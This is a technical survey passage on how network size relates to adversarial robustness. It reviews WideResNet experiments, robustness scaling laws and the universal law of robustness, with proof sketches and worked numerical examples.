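In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) separately varied the width and depth of WideResNets on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet is a ResNet with every layer widened by a chosen factor. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under a strong mixture of attacks. The first number in each cell is for training on CIFAR-10 alone, and the second is for training with 500,000 extra images labelled by a classifier.

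| Layers | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8% / 58.4% | 51.8% / 59.8% | 51.8% / 59.9% |
| 34 | 51.2% / 58.5% | 51.1% / 59.6% | 52.9% / 60.9% |
| 40 | 51.9% / 59.5% | 52.2% / 60.4% | 53.2% / 61.0% |
| 46 | 52.0% / 59.4% | 52.7% / 60.6% | 53.2% / 61.1% |

The smallest network has 36 million parameters and the largest has about seven times as many, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width and roughly in proportion to the depth. Going from the smallest to the largest raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points with CIFAR-10 alone and by 2.7 with the extra images. When Gowal and colleagues trained the smallest network ten times, its score varied by about 0.2 points. The overall trend is much larger than that variation, but some differences between neighbouring cells may be noise.

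At a similar parameter count, a deeper, narrower network can be more robust than a wider one. The network with 46 layers and a width factor of 15 is about the same size as the one with 28 layers and a width factor of 20, and takes about as long to train. The deeper one was more robust by 0.96 points with CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.66 with the extra images.

### Scaling laws since 2024

By 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had hundreds of millions of parameters and trained on tens of millions of artificial images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether that was a good use of computing power. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from generative models, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss, which combined performance on clean and attacked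 test images. For images of perfect quality, the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The last, E, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

The computation needed for training is proportional to network size times the amount of data (N × D), so the formula gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more data. With good artificial images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate. A hundred times more computing power calls for a network about nine times larger and about eleven times more images. In another fit, for poor-quality images, most of the extra computing power should go to the network, because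 additional images helped less.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their best network, trained with a larger budget, reached 73.7%. They also estimated that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computing power to reach the same loss, which implies about 2.2 times as many training images. So over a considerable range, more data can make up for fewer parameters.

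The formula also puts a limit on this exchange. More images shrink only the second term, so if a network is so small that A/N^α + E already exceeds the target loss, no amount of data will reach the target. This capacity requirement comes from a curve fitted to experiments, whereas the universal law comes from a proof. The fitted curve is also weak evidence about extreme sparsity, because the smallest network in the experiments had 6 million parameters, while the VGG16 at 99% sparsity that Sehwag and colleagues tested had about 153,000 weights.

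The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the network becomes. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would also be about 90%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like an object of another class. Some of the remaining errors at 8/255 therefore reflect a flaw in the test, and extra parameters can't remove them. The team estimates that even reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they consider impractical.

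*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar trend across many kinds of vision model, from ResNet50 to the much larger DINOv2-G. The average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. But the average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects and two collections of corrupted or unusual images, so it is weak evidence of robustness to PGD attacks, which search for the worst perturbation. The models also differed in architecture and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

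Size alone may not reliably make language models more robust. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for documents by converting queries and texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. With ordinary training, no scaling law fitted their adversarial robustness well. Adversarial training improved robustness at every size, and robustness then scaled smoothly with the number of parameters. Similarly, widening the CIFAR-10 networks of 2017 gave little protection against PGD until they also trained on PGD examples. Retrieval models don't hold conversations, however, so this result is only indirect evidence about whether larger chatbots are harder to manipulate.

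### Does width make a network less stable?

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) challenged the belief that adversarial training simply needs wider networks. They treated robust accuracy as depending on both clean accuracy and perturbation stability, which they defined as the share of images whose prediction, right or wrong, stays the same under every perturbation within the budget.

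Their training objective has a separate term for each part:

loss on clean images + λ × (loss on perturbed images − loss on clean images)

A larger λ puts more weight on keeping the loss the same under attack. With λ = 1, the clean losses cancel and the objective becomes the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The experiments used TRADES with λ = 6, the value its inventors had recommended. TRADES is a popular variant that replaces the difference in brackets with a measure of how much the network's predictions change under attack.

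Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 and measured each at its most robust point during training. Wider networks had higher clean accuracy but steadily lower perturbation stability. The two effects roughly cancelled for the widest networks, and the network with a width factor of 5 had slightly higher robust accuracy than the one with a width factor of 10, which has about four times as many weights.

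Their explanation uses the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss among the images an attacker can reach from a given picture. This slope limits how much an attack can raise the loss. Using a theoretical approximation for very wide networks, they argued that the slope tends to increase with width when λ stays the same. Researchers had often chosen λ on a small network and reused it on a wide one, which would put too little weight on stability in the wide network. On this account, extra width is useful only if λ is retuned. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ as networks get wider, and report that doing so makes wide networks more robust on standard benchmarks.

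The networks of Mądry and colleagues fit this account, since the wide one withstood attacks on a smaller share of the pictures it classified correctly than the narrower one did. The results of Gowal and colleagues mostly don't fit it, because doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 slightly raised that share at all four depths with the extra images, and at three of the four without them. At 46 layers with the extra images, it rose from 65% to 66%. This share isn't quite the same as perturbation stability, which also counts wrong predictions that don't change, but the disagreement suggests that whether width reduces stability depends on the training method.

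Weak attacks can also exaggerate the benefit of a larger network. Gowal and colleagues tested MART, a variant of adversarial training, on a network with 70 layers and 267 million parameters. Its robust accuracy was 71.1% against 20-step PGD and 60.6% against their stronger attacks. That gap of 10.5 points is about four times the gain in robust accuracy from the smallest to the largest network in their table. Xie and Yuille found that a weak attack could even reverse a ranking. Against 10-step PGD, a ResNet-152 trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images scored 56.2%, and one trained on adversarial images alone scored 52.5%. Against 2,000-step PGD, the network trained on the mixture scored 20.9% and the other scored 39.2%.

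### Parameters, width or tuning

The last pair of figures also shows how much training can matter when the number of parameters stays fixed. Removing the clean images from training raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-152 by 18.3 points, from 20.9%, while making the network more than four times as deep added only 4.5. Mixing clean and adversarial images had harmed robustness because of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch of images. The two kinds of image produce different averages. Keeping those averages separate recovered nearly all of the loss, giving 38.3% robust accuracy with the clean images still in the training set. A researcher who saw only the 20.9% result could easily have blamed a lack of capacity.

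On CIFAR-10, the 500,000 extra images improved the smallest network of Gowal and colleagues by 7.6 points, about three times the gain from a sevenfold increase in parameters. They later combined the extra images with better settings, including TRADES, a different activation function and averaging the weights during training. A network of the smallest size then reached 62.8%, above the 61.1% of the largest network in the table. The largest network they trained this way, with 267 million parameters, reached 65.9%, so size still helped after tuning. Without the extra images, the tuned network with 267 million parameters scored only 0.3 points more than a tuned one with 186 million, which suggests that adding parameters helps little when there is too little training data.

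Adversarial training of a dense network can fail completely below some size, as it did on MNIST. Above that size, more parameters keep improving robustness, but by less and less, provided that the data and training settings suit the larger network. These results support a weaker claim than "robustness needs a large network". They also don't establish whether the minimum size is a number of weights or a width, because making a dense network ten times wider also gives it about a hundred times as many weights. Unstructured pruning can separate the two because it removes weights without narrowing the layers. At 99% sparsity, a WideResNet-28-4 has only about 61,000 of its 6.1 million weights but the same number of channels in each layer.

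## What does the universal law of robustness prove?

Even if experiments find no robust weights for a small network, such weights may exist, but a proof can rule them out for every training method. Bubeck and Sellke proved such a result, the universal law of robustness, for networks that fit noisy labels. It grew out of a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about networks with one hidden layer, and it covers a very broad range of functions with adjustable parameters. Informally, a function that fits noisy labels with few parameters must be steep somewhere.

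### The statement

The training set consists of n independent samples (x_i, y_i) from one distribution. Each input x_i is a list of d numbers, and each label y_i is a number between −1 and 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each function in the class corresponds to a setting of p real parameters. The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly (a Lipschitz parametrisation).
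- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, or they come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions that do.
- The labels contain noise, so the noise level σ² is above zero.

Then, with high probability over the choice of training set, every function f in the class satisfies

if (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − ε, then L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

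The sum on the left is the training error under squared loss, L is the Lipschitz constant of f in the Euclidean norm, and C is a positive constant. Here ε is how far the training error lies below the noise level, not the attacker's budget. Bubeck and Sellke's original bound had ε in place of ε/σ. The revised bound is at least as strong, because σ can't exceed 1 when the labels lie between −1 and 1.

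The bound holds for all functions in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how anyone found the weights.

For the annotator who flips one label in ten, σ² is 0.36 and σ is 0.6. A network that fits every label, including the mistakes, has ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 0.6. A network with a training error of 0.18 has ε/σ = 0.3, which halves the minimum slope. The theorem places no restriction on a network whose training error is 0.36 or more.

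### How the proof works

Isoperimetry has an exact form. For every L-Lipschitz function f and every t ≥ 0,

P( |f(x) − E f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d t² / (2cL²) ),

where E f is the average of f over the inputs and c is a constant that depends on their distribution. The standard example is a Gaussian distribution in which each coordinate has variance 1/d, so that inputs have length about 1. There, c = 1. With d = 100, a function with L = 1, such as a single coordinate, has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The chance that it lies a full unit from its average is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰. A function with L = 10 can have a standard deviation of 1, so values a unit from its average are common.

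The proof is simplest when a fair coin decides whether each label is +1 or −1 and the function has to fit the labels exactly. Let f be an L-Lipschitz function chosen before the data is collected. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the rest. Since these values are 2 apart, at least one of them differs from the average of f by 1 or more. By isoperimetry, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). It must do so at about n/2 independent inputs, so multiplying the probabilities shows that f fits all the labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.

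A class of N such functions has N chances to fit the data, so the probability that any of them succeeds is at most

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp( log N − nd/L² ).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L², so a fit is plausible only if L is at least about √(nd/log N).

A network with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so the proof replaces them with a finite list. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, carries out this step with explicit constants. Suppose the parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and moving them by one unit changes the output by at most J. Among the settings whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, Peter picks a set spaced ε/(16J) apart. Every other L-Lipschitz function in the class then lies within ε/16 of a listed one, and if it fits the data, the listed one fits nearly as well. The list has N ≤ (48WJ/ε)^p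 entries, so log N ≤ p · log(48WJ/ε). Ignoring the logarithmic factor and substituting p for log N gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

Real labels aren't pure coin tosses, and real networks don't fit them perfectly. For the general case, write each label as y_i = g(x_i) + z_i, where g(x) is the average label for input x and z_i is the noise. In the annotator's dataset, g is +0.8 for a cat, so z is +0.2 when the label is right and −1.8 when it is wrong. Expanding the square gives

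training error = average of (f − g)² − 2 · average of z(f − g) + average of z².

The last term is close to σ² in any large sample, and the first can't be negative. The training error can therefore fall to σ² − ε only if the average of z(f − g) is at least about ε/2, which means f has to correlate with the noise.

Two parts of that average stay near zero for any f, because the noise is uncorrelated with g and itself averages to about zero, so adding a constant to f barely changes the result. The remaining part is the average of z_i · (f(x_i) − E f). The noise has typical size σ, and isoperimetry keeps f(x_i) − E f to a typical size of about L/√d. The products have mean zero, so their average over n samples is typically about σL/√(nd). An average of ε/2 is about ε√(nd)/(2σL) standard deviations from zero, which has a probability of about exp(−ε²nd/(σ²L²)), again leaving out constants. Requiring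 ε²nd/(σ²L²) to be at most log N, or about p, gives L ≥ (ε/σ)√(nd/p).

Only this last probability has to be multiplied by N, because the other approximations don't depend on which function is being tested and so need to hold only once. The minimum sample size in the theorem therefore depends on ε and the accepted chance of failure but not on p.

### An example with 10,000 samples

Suppose n = 10,000, d = 100, and a function fits coin-toss labels exactly, so ε = σ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a function from a class with 10,000 parameters must have L of at least √(1,000,000/10,000) = 10. The bound falls to 5 with 40,000 parameters, 2 with 250,000, and 1 with a million, so halving it takes four times as many parameters.

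These slopes are for inputs of length about 1, which in high dimensions are typically about 1.4 apart. Multiplying every input by ten would divide every slope by ten, but an attacker would need perturbations ten times as long to have the same effect. A value of L is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the data.

The bound matters mainly when p is between about n and nd. With far fewer than n parameters, the class is very unlikely to contain any function that fits the noise, however steep, as Peter proves with explicit constants. With about n parameters, L has to be about √d, which is just steep enough for the function to vary by one unit between typical inputs. Zhang and colleagues' construction, which memorises any labels with 2n + d parameters, would use 20,100 here, and its L would have to be at least about 7 if its weights stay within the theorem's limits. With more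 than nd parameters, the bound falls below 1 and adds nothing, because any function that gives +1 and −1 to two inputs 1.4 apart has an L of at least 2/1.4, or about 1.4.

The example illustrates how the bound scales, but the proved constants are much weaker. Peter's version is

L ≥ (ε/512) · √( nd/(cQ) ), with Q = p · log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that nε² ≥ 4,096 · log(16/δ). For ε = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, this takes about 30,000 samples, so 10,000 are too few. If W and J are both 1,000, the logarithm in the bound is about 18, which alone would lower the bound from 10 to about 2.4.

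The factor of 512 matters even more. Peter also proves that a fit below the noise level is very unlikely unless Q is above nε²/1,024. Substituting that value into his bound shows that, for Gaussian inputs with c = 1, the bound never requires L to exceed √d/16 when such a fit is likely. For d = 100, that is about 0.6, less than the slope of 1.4 that fitting opposite labels already requires. The dimension would have to exceed about 500 before the bound could require a steeper slope than that. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the best possible ones may be much larger. But putting a real network's n, d and p into √(nd/p) still means guessing the constant, even though the rate is proved.

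### A smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters

The rate itself can hardly improve, because Bubeck and Sellke also described a function that nearly meets it. Take n random points on the unit sphere, where n is at most polynomial in d. In high dimensions, every pair is almost certainly at least 1 apart. Now place a bump on each training input, with height equal to its label, and add the bumps together:

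f(x) = Σ y_i · b(‖x − x_i‖), where b(0) = 1 and b(r) = 0 for r ≥ 1.

This function fits every label exactly, including the noise. If b falls linearly from 1 at the centre to 0 at r = 1/2, the bumps don't overlap, and L is at most 2. Specifying the function takes d numbers for each centre and one for each label, or n(d + 1) in all. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is 1,010,000 parameters, close to the million at which the law allows L to be of order 1.

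A similar construction works with fewer parameters. It projects every input onto a fixed subspace with p/n dimensions and builds the bumps there, so each centre takes only p/n numbers. Keeping 25 of 100 dimensions uses about 250,000 parameters and roughly halves the distances between points, so the bumps have to be half as wide and twice as steep. In general, L grows to about √(nd/p), the same expression as in the lower bound. The construction works for p from a logarithmic factor above n up to nd.

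Neural networks can do nearly as well as a sum of bumps. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) constructs a network with one hidden layer that fits the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant when the inputs are well separated in high dimensions. The network has 2n hidden units, each with d incoming weights, so roughly 2n·d parameters.

### What each assumption does

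Without noise, a tiny class of functions could fit the data smoothly. For example, if every label were the first coordinate of its input, a single fixed function with L = 1 and no adjustable parameters would have zero training error. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that versions of the law hold without noise, but expect them to depend on how learning algorithms behave as well as on what the functions can represent.

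The factor d comes from isoperimetry. Without isoperimetry, a function can be smooth and still vary freely from one input to the next. Suppose each input comes from an enormous but finite set of points, all at least 1 apart. A function with L = 2 can take the values +1 and −1 on these points in any pattern. A random pattern matches n coin-toss labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a list of random patterns several times longer than 2ⁿ will probably contain a match. For such a list, log N is only about n, so a smooth fit no longer requires log N to be about nd. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. In the example with 10,000 samples and 10,000 parameters, this lowers the required slope from about 10 to about 1.

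The law allows the inputs to form clusters. Pictures of cats and pictures of dogs might each satisfy isoperimetry even if all the pictures together don't, because a smooth function can take one value on cats and another on dogs. Within each cluster the function is still nearly constant, so it can't fit the noise. But the number of clusters, k, must be small enough that k · log k is well below nε². If every input had its own cluster, as in the finite set of points, a smooth function could fit each label separately.

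Isoperimetry with a moderate constant c holds for suitably scaled Gaussian distributions, for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and for some curved surfaces. Bubeck and Sellke therefore consider it realistic even if images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. Peter points out that the proof uses d only through the isoperimetric inequality, so d can be any number that makes the inequality true for the data, such as an effective dimension. For real datasets, d must be estimated.

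The limit on the size of the parameters prevents a single parameter from encoding many. The bump function above has 1,010,000 parameters. Rounding each to six digits and writing them one after another gives a single whole number w with about six million digits. We can then define a class whose only parameter is w and whose functions are decoded from its digits, with gradual blending between neighbouring whole numbers. This class contains a smooth function that fits the data almost perfectly, even though p = 1 and √(nd/p) would require L to be about 1,000.

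The exact form of the law still holds, because W, the range of the parameter, has to be around 10 to the power of six million. Its natural logarithm is about 14 million, so Q is about 14 million and the bound on L is below 1. Q measures how much information the parameters can hold, and the parameter count p is a good substitute for Q only if each parameter holds a moderate amount.

This loophole also exists for neural networks. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with weights of unlimited size that violate the simple form of the law. Shmalo shows that two-layer networks can't violate it if their activation function is made of straight pieces, like ReLU. In such a network, each hidden unit bends the function along its own plane. Bends along different planes can't cancel each other, so a smooth function can have only mild bends, however large the weights are.

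Depth affects the bound through J, the largest change in output that a small change in the parameters can cause. In a network with D layers, every later layer can amplify a change to an early weight, so J can grow exponentially with D. The bound depends on the logarithm of J, which then grows in proportion to D, so Bubeck and Sellke obtain a bound of order √(nd/(Dp)). For a network with 100 layers, this is a tenth of the bound without D. The dependence on D may come only from this way of counting functions, so the weaker bound doesn't prove that deep networks can fit noise more smoothly.

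If a network's p weights are 32-bit numbers, they have at most 2^(32p) settings, so log N is at most about 22p at any depth, and the argument for finite classes applies without W or J. In a convolutional network, p counts each filter weight once, even though the network uses it at many positions in the image. In a pruned network, counting the surviving weights may not be enough, because a mask chosen using the data also holds information.

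### Fitting noise, steep slopes and successful attacks

A classifier can have perfect training accuracy and still fall outside the theorem. Suppose that it gives every training picture a score of +0.1 or −0.1 with the same sign as its label, including the wrong labels. Its squared error is 0.9² = 0.81, well above the annotator's noise level of 0.36. Rescaling brings it back within the theorem. If every score has the correct sign and a size of at least m, then dividing the scores by m and cutting them off at −1 and +1 reproduces the labels exactly. The new function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/m. With ε = σ², the law gives

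m/L ≤ C′ · (1/σ) · √(p/(nd)),

where C′ is another constant and logarithms are again left out. The left side is the radius that a margin of m guarantees on every training picture. So the law limits the robustness that the global Lipschitz constant can certify for a network that fits noise. With coin-toss labels, 10,000 samples, 100 dimensions and 10,000 parameters, that radius is at most about 0.1, compared with a typical distance of 1.4 between inputs.

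The true safe radius may be larger, because L is the function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that an interpolating function can have an exponentially small average squared slope, so it can be almost flat at a typical input. But this doesn't guarantee that the input is safe, because an attacker may be able to push it into a steep region.

The theorem uses ℓ2, which also makes it harder to compare with experiments, most of which use ℓ∞. A perturbation's ℓ∞ length is never greater than its ℓ2 length, so the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ is at least as large as the one in ℓ2. The lower bound therefore also holds for ℓ∞, but the ℓ∞ constant can be up to √d times larger than the ℓ2 constant, and the theorem doesn't determine how much larger it is. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version designed for ℓ∞ is also true.

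A small network can also avoid the steep slopes by not fitting the noise. The law implies that a function with Lipschitz constant L can get its training error at most about σL√(p/(nd)) below σ². For L = 1 and σ = 1, with 10,000 samples, 100 dimensions and 10,000 parameters, this limit is about 0.1. Bubeck and Sellke present this as a generalisation bound, meaning that smooth functions with few parameters can't overfit much. They also suggest that stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large network.

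A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee good results on new data. The bump function with n(d + 1) parameters is smooth and fits every training label, but a new random point on the sphere is almost always too far from the training points to fall within a bump. The function gives such a point a score of 0, which does not predict its label. Because the function also fits mislabelled training pictures smoothly, it gives the wrong answer for everything close to them.

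*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general inequality. Suppose a function fits every training label exactly and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ. The function's average squared error under attack is then at most L²ρ² on the training set, but at least σ² on new data. With L = 1, ρ = 0.3 and the annotator's labels, these limits are 0.09 and 0.36. Making the function smoother lowers only the limit for the training set. The 0.36 is partly an artefact of scoring the function against labels that contain the same mistakes, because no function could do better on those labels. Even so, the inequality shows why robustness on the training set is poor evidence about robust test accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust error on new data as an open problem.

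Having nd parameters isn't enough for robustness either. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two simplified models of neural networks. In a random-features model, the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the output layer learns. They proved that this model isn't robust, however many parameters it has. The other model, the neural tangent kernel, approximates how a network's output changes when all its weights move slightly from their starting values. With an activation function whose output doesn't depend on the sign of its input, this model is robust once it has as many parameters as the law requires. Robustness therefore also depends on which weights can learn and on the activation function.

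## Do other theorems also demand more parameters for robust learning?

Several other theorems show that robust learning takes a larger network than ordinary learning, but they measure size and robustness in different ways. Some count neurons or all entries of the weight matrices, including zeros, and those counts barely change when unstructured pruning removes 99% of the weights. Theorems that count only nonzero weights apply more directly to pruned networks. But many of them concern the hardest possible dataset, and real images may need far fewer parameters.

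### Counting neurons instead of weights

Before the universal law, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj considered n random points on the unit sphere, each with a coin-toss label, and a network with one hidden layer of k neurons and weights of any size. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least

L ≥ c · √(n/k)

for some positive constant c. A smooth fit would then take about one neuron per data point. Each neuron has d incoming weights, so p is about kd, and √(n/k) is the same as the universal law's √(nd/p). The difference is that Bubeck and Sellke's proof limits the size of the weights.

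In July 2026, Shmalo proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for every continuous activation function made of straight pieces. The proof lists the functions a network can compute instead of its weight settings, because no finite list of settings can cover weights of unlimited size. When such a network computes a smooth function, the slope changes by at most 2L at each bend. This limit keeps the set of functions small enough for an argument like the one behind the universal law. For other activation functions, Shmalo proved the full conjecture only for very narrow networks.

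Another version of the theorem replaces the number of neurons with the number of different planes along which the function bends. Unstructured pruning hardly affects this number, because a neuron that keeps only eight of its 784 incoming weights still bends the function along a plane.

Golubeva and colleagues compared two networks with 3,970 weights each, one with five neurons and the other with 640. Suppose both had to fit coin-toss labels on 2,000 random inputs with 784 dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, √(n/k) is 20 for the narrow network and 1.8 for the wide one. The universal law depends on the number of weights, so it gives √(2,000 × 784 / 3,970), or about 20, for both, as long as the choice of mask didn't depend on the data. Both bounds hold at once, so the stricter one still applies to the wide network despite its extra neurons.

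### Weaker assumptions about the data

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a bound of order √(n/p) that holds for any data in a bounded region and in any norm, including the ℓ∞ norm used in most experiments. Wu and colleagues present it as confirming the two-layer conjecture for weights of limited size. But the conjecture counts neurons, and with about d weights per neuron, √(n/p) is smaller than √(n/k) by a factor of √d. They also suggest that about n parameters, instead of nd, may be enough to fit general data robustly. As an example, they point out that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their theorem can't establish that n parameters are enough, because a lower bound that fails to rule out small networks doesn't show that those networks can fit the data robustly.

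They prove a second bound, of order n^(1/d), that doesn't involve the number of parameters. As the number of points in a bounded region grows, the distances between them shrink, and a function that fits noisy labels has to change over those short distances. For 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is 8.7 in five dimensions, 1.7 in 20 and 1.004 in 3,072, so the bound matters only for data with very few dimensions or for enormous datasets. The bound is the same for a pruned network and its dense parent, so it can't explain a difference between them.

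Peter keeps the factor d in the universal law and relaxes other assumptions:

- **Heavier tails.** Isoperimetry makes large deviations as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Peter shows that exponentially rare deviations are enough, which extends the law to log-concave distributions (those whose density has a concave logarithm) with a small loss that depends on log d.
- **Uneven clusters.** When the data come from several clusters, the bound can use the average of their isoperimetry constants instead of the worst one. If 10% of the data have c = 10 and the rest have c = 1, the average is 1.9, which raises the bound on L by a factor of about 2.3.
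- **Several outputs.** With ten outputs, the bound on the Lipschitz constant may be weaker by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The loss disappears if the noise doesn't depend on the input.
- **Dependent samples.** The rate stays the same when each input depends on the previous one, as in a Markov chain, but the theorem then needs more samples.

The version for heavier tails holds only if Q, the measure of how much information the parameters can hold, is at most 61n. In the earlier example where W and J were both 1,000, the logarithm in Q was about 18, so this cap would allow about 3.4 parameters per training example, or 170,000 for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, with 117,000 weights, would fall under the cap, while the dense ResNet-18 would have about 70 times as many weights as the cap allows. Peter proves that some cap of this kind is necessary, though it may not have to be 61n.

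These extensions count parameters as the universal law does, so they also omit the information in a mask chosen from the data. As Peter notes, Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the law to sparse networks by using an effective parameter count. This count includes the mutual information between the mask and the data, which measures how much knowing the data reduces uncertainty about the mask.

### Average distance to the decision boundary

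von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance S from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. This distance is a more direct measure of robustness. It also makes sense for classifiers whose output jumps, and rescaling a network's scores doesn't change it.

Their theorem covers a finite collection of two-class classifiers. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which must be at least n, and let R* be the lowest error rate on new data that any of them achieves. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry with constant c and the sample is large enough, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at most R* − ε has

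S < max{ (3K/ε) · √(cp/(nd)), √((8c/d) · log(6K/ε)) },

where K is a constant. Here p is on top because a large S is desirable, whereas a large L is not. When d is large, a classifier that fits noise can keep an average distance of order 1 only if p is about nd, as in the universal law. The theorem also needs a mild condition on the shape of the regions that the classifier assigns to each class. Without that condition, S is at most of order p/(n√d), so the minimum p falls from about nd to about n√d. For 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, that is a fall from a million to 100,000.

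If S, the average distance from an input to the boundary, is small, attacks are possible. A steep slope doesn't guarantee this, because it may lie far from the data. At most half of all inputs can lie farther than 2S from the boundary, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget slightly above 2S can change the label of at least half of them.

The theorem also applies to pruned networks, because a finite collection can include every possible mask. If s weights survive and each is a 32-bit number, their values contribute about 22s to p. At 99% sparsity, choosing which weights survive adds at most about 5.6s. So even if someone chooses the mask after seeing the data, p is at most about 28s, and the theorem applies to all the sparse networks at once. von Berg and colleagues point out that the theorem also covers spiking networks, such as those that Schmolli and colleagues pruned.

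In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances to the boundary and better test accuracy, which is consistent with the theory. But widening a network normally adds weights too, so these experiments don't show whether the width or the number of weights matters.

### Robustly fitting every possible dataset

Combinatorial arguments give similar parameter counts without assuming noise or isoperimetry. They use the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares the VC dimension a class needs for ordinary interpolation with the one it needs for robust interpolation.

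Take any n points that are more than 2δ apart, with any labels. Ordinary interpolation requires the class to contain a classifier that labels every point correctly. A four-layer network with about n parameters can do this, and its VC dimension is at most of order n log n. Robust interpolation requires the right label throughout a ball of radius δ around each point, and Gao and colleagues proved that this takes a VC dimension of at least nd/2:

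1. Place n/2 centres along a line, 6δ apart. Around each centre, put d points, each a tiny step from the centre along a different axis.
2. Choose any labels for these nd/2 points. In each cluster, a flat plane separates the positive points from the negative ones. The points are so close together that a ball of radius δ on one side of the plane can cover all the positive points, and a ball on the other side can cover all the negative ones.
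3. There are now n separate balls. A class capable of robust interpolation contains a classifier that gives every ball the right label, and this classifier also labels all nd/2 points correctly.

A network with H layers and W weights has a VC dimension of at most order H·W·log W, so at a fixed depth it needs about nd weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a pruned network with a fixed mask, W is the number of surviving weights. But the theorem requires one architecture to handle every arrangement of points and labels, whereas people choose a mask for a single dataset. A sparse network could fail this requirement and still fit that dataset robustly.

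The required size also depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, divide the radius of the protected balls by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels, and call this ratio ρ. At ρ = 1, balls with different labels touch, and no continuous function can give both the right label. For ratios below 1, they ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any n points in d dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it needs at least

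ρ² · min(n, d) · d + d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √n.

The number that is enough, apart from d parameters for reading the input, takes three forms:

- √n, when ρ is at most 1/(5n√d);
- n · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), when ρ lies between that value and 1/(5√d), if the network may misclassify an arbitrarily small part of each ball;
- n · d² · ρ⁴, when ρ is larger.

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

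| Ratio ρ | Parameters needed, at least | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6 million |
| 0.9 | 8,400 | 66 million |

For very small perturbations, robustness requires no extra parameters. For large ones, the two bounds differ by a factor of thousands, so they don't settle whether robustness requires nd parameters, which is a million here. At ρ = 0.1, about 10,000 parameters are enough, a hundredth of nd. This is compatible with the universal law, which allows a certified radius of about 0.1 for 10,000 parameters. Random points on the unit sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so ρ = 0.1 means robustness within a radius of at most about 0.07.

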